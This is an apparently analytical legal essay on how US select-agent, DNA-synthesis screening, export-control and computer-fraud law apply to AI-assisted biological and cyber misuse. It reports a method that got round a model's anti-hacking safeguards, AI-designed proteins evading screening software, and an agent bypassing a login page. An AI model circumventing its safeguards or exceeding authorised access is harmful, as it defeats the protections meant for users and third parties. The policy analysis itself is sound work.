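All of these rules govern the possession of materials, not information. A student can keep the published genome of the Ebola virus on a laptop without telling CDC, but a laboratory needs a certificate to possess the RNA itself. The regulations' information security provisions only require registered laboratories to protect their own systems and records. A model that prints a dangerous sequence therefore does not transfer a select agent, and neither does a company that publishes model weights (Case B). Of the possible targets, the rules apply only to the user, and only once the user has something physical.

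### A designed toxin that is not on the list

A list of dangerous pathogens lets scientists know exactly what the law requires. An inspector who finds plague bacteria in a freezer can confirm a violation with a laboratory test and a check of the register. But the list covers only the pathogens someone thought to include.

Suppose a chemist uses an AI model to design a protein that poisons cells in the same way as a listed toxin but has a very different sequence of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. The regulations' definition of "toxin" includes this protein because it covers synthesised molecules of any origin, but only listed toxins require registration. Ricin with a few amino acids changed would still be a modified version of a listed toxin, but a protein with an unrelated sequence probably wouldn't be. American courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute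 in the defendant's favour.

Drafters can write a list to cover some variants it doesn't name. CDC's entry for conotoxins, a family of poisons from cone snails, is a pattern that fixes some amino acids and lets others vary. Section 175c, a separate smallpox statute with a minimum sentence of 25 years, covers any virus that can cause the disease in humans, along with any derivative of the main smallpox virus that shares more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. The first of these tests is based on what a virus does, and the second on how closely it resembles a known one. A test of resemblance would not cover a designed protein that resembles nothing on the list, whatever percentage the test used.

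If the chemist means to poison someone, the weapons offence in section 175 still applies, because its purpose test does not depend on a list. If the chemist has a peaceful research purpose but keeps the protein in a freezer that anyone could open, section 175 does not apply. The select agent rules do not apply either, because the protein is not on the list, so nobody checks the staff or the locks.

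One way to close this gap is to define the danger by what a thing does. American research policy moved in that direction in July 2026, with a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a biological agent more harmful. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it replaced a mainly list-based approach with one that can apply to any biological agent. It also requires institutions to assess all their life-science research, including work nobody thought was risky. With a list, most biologists can confirm in a minute that the rules don't apply to them, but a test of function requires someone to make a judgement about every project, and reasonable people may disagree.

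### Where a design becomes a physical thing

Biologists write a gene as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so an AI model can produce one as text. The text is harmless until someone makes a DNA molecule with that sequence and uses it, usually in a living cell. Most laboratories that need long stretches of DNA send the sequence to a synthesis company, which mails them the DNA, or print it themselves on a benchtop machine.

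Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls DNA synthesis companies "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". AI models can run anywhere and designs can be emailed across borders, but a synthesis company has a physical address, knows its customer's name and can refuse an order before making the DNA. It doesn't need to know the motive behind an order to refuse it. An order for a dangerous sequence looks the same whether it comes from a terrorist or from an AI agent acting unprompted, and a good check would stop both.

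A company normally makes two checks. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and staff verify the customer's identity and that they have a legitimate use. The software has mostly looked for resemblance, so it has the same weakness as a list. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that a study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned with AI could evade the screening software, although the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The screening companies fixed their software and sent out the updates before the study appeared, but this depended on well-meaning researchers finding the problem first.

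Screening orders for synthetic DNA doesn't cover every way to make a chemical or biological weapon. Chemical weapons need no DNA, some toxins come from plants, and a person can grow a natural microbe without ordering its genes. Synthesis matters most for designs that do not exist in nature, and a list of dangerous pathogens is most likely to miss those designs.

Existing law already restricts DNA sellers to some extent. If a company makes DNA that can produce a listed virus, the DNA is itself a select agent, and sending it to an unregistered customer can be a crime under section 175b. But these rules do not cover fragments too short to produce the virus. A company that never looked at the sequence could also argue that it did not know what it was selling, since courts usually presume that a defendant must know the facts that make an item illegal. A duty to screen orders would remove this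 excuse, which gives careless companies some reason not to check what they sell, much as the law gives AI companies some reason not to read their chat logs.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

Concern about made-to-order DNA is older than capable AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals. Private organisations had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, and the health department issued federal guidance in 2010. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, was an early defence of voluntary guidelines, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change. That was a fair worry about a fast-moving technology, but a company that screens voluntarily pays for staff and software while its less careful competitors do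 not. The department's later guidance, explained in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, extended the advice to makers of benchtop machines but still only made recommendations.

In 2024 the White House tried to use the government's buying power through a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they were screening. Most of these researchers had to check for that declaration from 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that called for the framework to be revised or replaced. The order directed the White House science office to add means of enforcement, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American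 Biotech*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own declarations, and proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

The replacement framework was due in August 2025 and came out 15 months late. In the meantime, the old framework was due to change on 13 October 2026, in what Ram describes as a shift "from resemblance to function". Companies would have to detect sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the guidance on how to do this had still not appeared.

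On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy called NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone doing life-science research with federal money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders of 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more. Under the 2024 framework, companies screened in stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

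The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test suppliers by placing orders they should catch. Because the threat keeps changing, this approach should work better than a list that takes years to update. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NSTM-6 is binding only as a condition of federal funding. A researcher who violates it can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. A false claim of compliance can also lead to liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. None of these penalties apply to a company that sells unscreened DNA to a private customer. NTI points out that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen all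 of them but does not have to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports American biologists' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but noted that it leaves fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take them back.

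### Bills, and rules in other places

Only Congress can impose a screening duty on the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

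Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and NTI says that major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the entire market. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want their rivals to do the same, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that industry could capture its regulator. But neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

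California acted earlier on a small scale, with a 2022 statute on where its public universities buy synthetic genes. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. Hopkins expects American rules to spread through trade, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but it would do little about a small foreign company that has never sold to an American university, and a careful attacker would look for one.

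The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Since that could leave nearly a fifth who do not do both, it also wants enough secrecy that a criminal cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax.

### Case A up to the order

Suppose the person in Case A wants a biological weapon, works alone without federal funding, and gets an answer from the model. How the law applies depends partly on whether the biological agent is on the list of dangerous pathogens.

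| What the person does | A listed agent | A new, unlisted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a model general questions about it | Lawful | Lawful |
| Saves a genome or a design as a file | Lawful, though the file may become evidence | The same |
| Buys ordinary laboratory equipment | Lawful, unless prosecutors can prove a weapons purpose and a substantial step toward the crime | The same |
| Orders the DNA | Probably an attempt under section 175, if prosecutors can prove the purpose | The same |
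| Receives and keeps the DNA | A crime under section 175b without proof of purpose, if the DNA itself counts as a select agent | A crime only if section 175's purpose test applies |

The select agent list makes no legal difference until the DNA is delivered (the final row). Before then, a prosecution depends on proving what the person intended, and the select agent rules give the police no separate reason to intervene. Section 175b does not punish attempts, so someone who orders a listed virus's genome and is refused has not committed its possession offence. Refusing the order prevents the harm, but it leaves prosecutors with the harder charge, which requires proof of intent.

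Because the person in Case A is spending private money, no federal law requires the supplier to screen the order. Many suppliers would screen it anyway, and one that found a match could refuse the order and call the FBI. The strictest American screening rules currently apply to customers who, unlike this person, have a university affiliation, a grant and a lot to lose.

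## Export controls on equipment, know-how and model weights

Export controls govern which goods and know-how may leave the United States, while the rules on select agents and synthetic DNA cover what people may hold and buy within the country. An American company can sell a fermenter (a sealed tank for growing microbes) to a vaccine maker in Ohio without asking the government, but it may need a licence to ship the same tank abroad, where somebody could use it to grow anthrax.

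Since January 2025 the US government has tried to apply these controls to AI in three ways. It put model weights on its control list, ordered a company to cut off foreign users of two models, and restricted the renting of AI chips through data centres in other countries.

### Agreements among exporting countries

Iraq made the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s partly with ingredients and equipment from ordinary Western companies. Australia proposed that exporting countries align their licensing rules to stop such sales, and the Australia Group first met in 1985. The group now has 43 members, including the European Union. Its control lists cover chemical ingredients, pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters. If one member has refused a sale, any other member is expected to consult it before approving the same sale.

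Since 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated its members' export controls on conventional arms and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include Russia but not China.

Neither group is based on a treaty, although Resolution 1540 separately obliges every state to control exports of weapons-related materials. Both groups decide by consensus, and their decisions bind exporters only once governments put them into national law. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar has struggled to agree on controls for new technology because a single member can block a change. The United States, several allies and the European Union have responded by adding items such as quantum computers to their own control lists.

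The Australia Group control that comes closest to covering AI applies to software for machines that assemble DNA. The United States adopted it in 2021. It covers software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data, but only if the software is for one of the listed machines, so it does not cover a model that suggests a sequence on an ordinary laptop. In January 2025 the United States, acting alone, listed some advanced instruments for measuring cells and proteins, partly because their data could help train biological AI models. Neither group appears to have listed AI models or general biological design software in 2025 or 2026, so the American controls on models have been unilateral.

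### How the American rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Each entry on the regulations' control list has a five-character number. In 2B352, which covers fermenters and other biological equipment, the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for production equipment. In 4E091, the number BIS created for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The number and the destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence. Most unlisted goods can go to most countries without one.

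The export-control statute defines "technology" as information "in tangible or intangible form" that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item (quoted in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, 2026). This can include blueprints and spoken advice.

A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer in Boston who explains a controlled process to a Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil, unless the colleague holds a green card. The colleague must learn something for this to count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which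 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one.

Catch-all controls cover items that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if it knows that the item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. The required mental state therefore falls somewhere between knowledge and recklessness. BIS can also notify a company by "is informed" letter that a particular export needs a licence, after which the company can't claim ignorance.

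Another rule applies to people and companies rather than items. US citizens, permanent residents and companies may not "support" a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere without a licence, even if nothing they use comes from the United States. For example, the rule covers an American chemist in Dubai who advises such a programme using a Swiss textbook and a German flask.

According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS warned in May 2025 that suppliers may need a licence to provide advanced chips, or support of any kind, for training an AI model on behalf of a Chinese company. The warning applies when the supplier knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

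The penalties also differ from those for the weapons offences. A company that exports a listed item without a licence can owe a civil fine even if it made an honest mistake. A person can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, but only if prosecutors prove that they acted wilfully.

### The exclusion for published information

The regulations do not cover most published information and software, meaning material made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. A laboratory can send a published microbiology paper to any country without a licence, even if it would need one to send its bacteria.

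Suppose the person in Case A lives abroad and asks an American company's model how to grow a listed pathogen. If the model repeats a published paper, the exclusion applies. If it works out an unpublished step that production requires, the answer may be controlled technology, and the company may have exported it without a licence. The exclusion is therefore a crude test of uplift, because it exempts only what the person could have looked up. Giving the same unpublished step to an American in Ohio would not be an export. Where there is an export, the government could seek a civil penalty without proving that any employee knew about the conversation, whereas the need to prove knowledge protects developers under the weapons statutes. No agency appears to have brought such a case.

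The exclusion exists partly because of the First Amendment. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program, because it classed encryption as a munition. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place.

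Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. But it did not strike down the export regulations, and it accepted that the government has more room to regulate code because code also makes computers do things.

The free-speech argument is harder to make for model weights than for Bernstein's program, because weights are produced by training, not written by a person, and nobody can read them the way one reads source code. A company could still argue that publishing weights is a form of scientific communication because it lets other researchers study them. The government has narrowed the exclusion at least once. Since 2020, files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun have remained under the export rules even after somebody posts them online.

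### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Wassenaar's members have already tried to control a kind of software by what it can do. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, they added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list. To count as intrusion software, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make another program run instructions from outside.

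The members listed the systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They meant to restrict exports of a spyware company's control console without covering infected phones, because otherwise the owner of an infected phone would be an exporter every time she carried it across a border.

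Security researchers objected strongly when BIS proposed in May 2015 to adopt the controls. The rules could have required licences for defensive work, and attackers would not have applied for them. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write code that exploits it, and an explanation of that code is technology for developing intrusion software. An American could have needed a licence to email the explanation to a software maker in Germany so that the company could fix its own product. A security team in Texas could have needed one to share the explanation with an Indian member.

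BIS did not adopt that version, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In 2017 the members narrowed "operating or communicating with" to "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. BIS adopted the revised text in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, and added a licence exception for cybersecurity exports. The exception covers most sales to most countries, with tighter limits on government customers in countries of concern. It does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

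The drafters first defined the software by what it does, but found they also needed a test of purpose. A tool for breaking into computers works the same way for a defender as for a criminal, so a definition based on capability alone was bound to cover both.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created control number 4E091. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that 4E091 covered the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic).

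A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which a model trains. For a model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶,

which is just over the threshold.

Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and denial for everyone else. The rule also covered models trained in foreign data centres, and later fine-tuned versions of them, if the data centres' advanced chips were subject to American law (BIS, 2025). BIS warned cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a customer based outside the allied group to train a model of this size and the customer then exported the weights without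 a licence. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) points out that this indirectly restricted renting computing power to Chinese developers.

The entry did not cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved.

To see how the rule would have worked, suppose two American companies each train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and no more powerful open model exists. One company keeps its weights private and the other publishes them. India was not among the 18 allies.

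| What the company does | Closed model | Open-weight model, after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights on a server in Texas | No export | No export |
| Sends them to its own data centre in India | Licence exception available if the site meets BIS's security conditions | No licence |
| Sends them to an Indian hospital company | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | No licence |
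| Lets the hospital send questions to a model in Texas | Not covered, because the weights stay put | Not covered |

The rule treats the two models in opposite ways, even though they may be equally good at explaining how to make a nerve agent. The first company can't send its weights to one Indian hospital, but it could escape the rule by posting them for anyone to download. Case B is therefore lawful. The practical argument for the distinction was that controlling something anyone can already download accomplishes very little, but this doesn't explain why the first download should be exempt.

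### Was 4E091 ever repealed?

Companies had to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. Several later accounts treat this announcement as the repeal, including Harvard Law Review, which says that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) says that President Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office. Both are wrong, because an agency normally has to publish a new rule to remove an old one, and BIS had not done so.

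The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, summarises the GAO's decision of 12 May 2026. The GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, because it suspended licensing requirements for everybody, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The GAO can't force an agency to enforce anything, so the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force even though the government had promised not to enforce it. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their exports against the Diffusion Rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

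BIS removed 4E091, the control on model weights, through an interim rule released on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also removes the provision on weights trained abroad and was due to take effect on publication on 19 November. The control was therefore in the regulations for about 22 months, and BIS never enforced it.

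### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first known use of export authority against a particular frontier model did not rely on 4E091, although that entry was still codified at the time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, available only to selected customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

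Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its central demand, that the company get a licence before exporting either model to any country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

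The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's later account as summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said instead that the method made a cyber weapon operable. The public evidence doesn't settle which of them was right. But defenders routinely read code to find flaws, so the government had run into the old problem with intrusion software.

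Mondaq identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, a catch-all for items that may end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of such diversion in China, Russia and elsewhere.

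A licence requirement limited to China and Russia would have been easy to avoid, because a spy can sign up from any country. But section 744.22 concerns particular military users, and Mondaq found no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person. It is hard to see why a Canadian accountant would have posed a greater risk of diversion than an American one.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the export rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item, which doesn't fit a service that anyone can call at any time. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside the rules if the provider transferred no technology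 or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

The first of Commerce's two possible replies is that access to a model gradually reveals its abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers this with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States but less so for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an ordinary export.

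The second reply, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that the answers themselves may be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. The same reasoning might apply to a pathogen recipe in Case A, and it seems the better of the two theories because the user does receive the answer. It would support a control on dangerous answers, but the letter named two whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

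Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software, because so many people used Fable. That looks like the weakest argument on the company's side, because Anthropic had let millions of people use the model without ever giving them the software.

Commerce might have been able to rely on 4E091, which was still in force and whose threshold Fable's weights may well have met. But the entry covered the movement of weights, so it would not have reached ordinary users, and the government would have had to enforce a rule it had publicly disowned. Mondaq mentions a tidier option, a temporary category on the control list in which BIS could publish technical thresholds for all developers.

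On 26 June Commerce let a group of approved American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. Under Lutnick's terms, reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of suspension and blames the lack of any intermediate remedy. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but Commerce ended the controls by letter a week later, leaving the central question about access open.

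### Renting chips from another country

The interim rule that removed 4E091 was mainly about chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting the chips in data centres outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

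Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If the data centre won't give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows.

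The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At a typical 40 per cent efficiency, 750 of these chips would take more than five years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of the old weights threshold, so the new rule affects customers with far too little computing power to train a frontier model.

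BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of smuggling. Recipients headquartered in the United States or with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has authority for all of this. The agency used to advise that providing computing power was outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Remote Access Security Act has not become law. Requiring a licence to ship a chip to a known end use is an ordinary export control. BIS's authority is more doubtful when a data centre in Malaysia that already owns its chips takes on a Chinese customer. BIS calls this change of use a "transfer", although the chips do not move.

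BIS also says that an October 2023 rule already barred some of these arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company is the main remote user. That is hard to reconcile with its comment that month, quoted in *Throwing Away the Toaster*, that it was still evaluating how to deal with rented computing power.

### What a model does, or who has it

American officials have mostly justified these controls by citing misuse. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) notes that the background to the Diffusion Rule mentioned malicious actors who might use AI for cyberattacks and human rights violations. But the rule sorted countries into three groups, in what the firm calls "a global rationing system". BIS placed companies in that system based on where they were headquartered, without asking whether their models could help anyone make a weapon.

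Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the licence requirement in the November 2026 rule also depends on the end customer. A Chinese hospital group training a cancer model counts toward the limit, but an American extremist renting the same chips does not. The one use-based exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

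Commercial interests complicate even the national-security purpose. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, more than a thousand times the number that a Chinese company may now rent abroad without triggering the licence requirement. None of the chips had shipped by then. Strict controls may also push foreign customers who fear being cut off towards other countries' technology, a risk that CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* identifies in the Fable episode.

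There is a reasonable case for controlling who holds a model. A foreign intelligence service that has the weights can remove the safeguards, and the threat of prosecution in the United States won't deter it. Denying it the weights or the chips may be the only measure available. But these controls don't address misuse by people in places where the technology is allowed. The catch-all controls and the licence exception for cybersecurity tools come closest to regulating technology by how people will use it, and both depend on what an exporter knows about another person's plans.

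When a model acts on an unintended goal, there may be no other person receiving it. If the model is running inside its developer's own data centre, it has not crossed a border or changed hands, and the developer would need no export licence to keep running it.

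## Computer-crime statutes and people who use AI to break in

Computer-crime law punishes people for what they do to somebody else's computer, regardless of who holds a technology or whether it crosses a border. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1984 and at first protected only government computers and those holding financial data or national security secrets. It now covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce.

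### The offences one by one

18 U.S.C. § 1030 contains seven groups of offences. Those in the table matter most when someone uses AI to break in. "Serious harm" in the last column covers several harms, including $5,000 of losses in a year, physical injury, a threat to public safety, and damage to ten or more computers.

| Provision | What the person does | What the prosecutor must prove about the person's mind | Maximum prison term, first offence |
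|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond it, and obtains information | Intent to access | 1 year; 5 if done for gain or to further another crime, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(4) | Does so to further a fraud, and obtains something of value | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knowledge of the sending, and intent to cause damage | 10 years for serious harm, up to life if someone dies; otherwise 1 |
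| (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and damages it | Intent to access, and recklessness about the damage | 5 years for serious harm; otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorisation, causing damage and loss | Intent to access; nothing about the damage | 1 year |
| (a)(6) | Traffics in passwords or similar information | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | 1 year |

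Suppose a hacker enters a hospital's network with a stolen password. Copying the patient records violates (a)(2), and using them to bill an insurer for imaginary treatments also violates (a)(4). Sending a program that scrambles the records is intentional damage under (a)(5)(A). If the hacker only wanted to copy the records but crashed the server, the charge depends on whether the hacker realised this might happen. Selling the password to another fraudster violates (a)(6).

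The strict rule in (a)(5)(C) has a well-known precedent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines, though he hadn't meant to disable any. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access, and the statute did not require him to intend the harm.

Under (a)(5)(B) and (C), the damage can therefore be reckless or even accidental, but the person must have intended to access the computer. Under (a)(5)(A), which doesn't mention access, the person must have intended to cause damage. None of the seven groups covers a person who merely takes a risk that a break-in will happen.

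### "Without authorization" after Van Buren

Most of these offences depend on whether the person had permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant in Georgia who had searched a licence-plate database for money. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Six of the nine justices held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to open the database and his reason for opening it did not matter.

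The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A nurse whose login opens every patient's file doesn't violate the CFAA by looking up her ex-husband, although she may break other laws and lose her job. She probably does violate it if the hospital's system blocks her from the payroll files and she gets in with a colleague's password. This test depends on access rather than purpose, unlike the weapons treaties, under which purpose decides whether a drum of toxin is legal.

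The Supreme Court didn't decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised, or whether a contract or workplace policy can too. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting publicly available data does not count as access without authorisation, since anyone can open a public page.

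The Justice Department added its own limits in May 2022. Under its charging policy, prosecutors may bring a case for access "without authorization" only if nobody with the power to permit the access had done so and the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough on its own, though prosecutors may treat permission as withdrawn once the defendant has received and understood a clear written demand to stop. The policy also bars charges for good-faith security research. It binds federal prosecutors but not private plaintiffs, and the Department can change it at any time.

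In cases involving AI, awareness matters more than the other requirements. Someone who gives an agent a stolen password and tells it to log in knows why the login is illegal, but a user who asks an agent to find cheap flights may not know that it bypassed a login page to find them.

### The victim's own lawsuit

Section 1030(g) lets a victim sue the violator within two years. The victim must show one of five kinds of harm, usually $5,000 of losses in a year. The cost of investigating the intrusion counts towards that figure.

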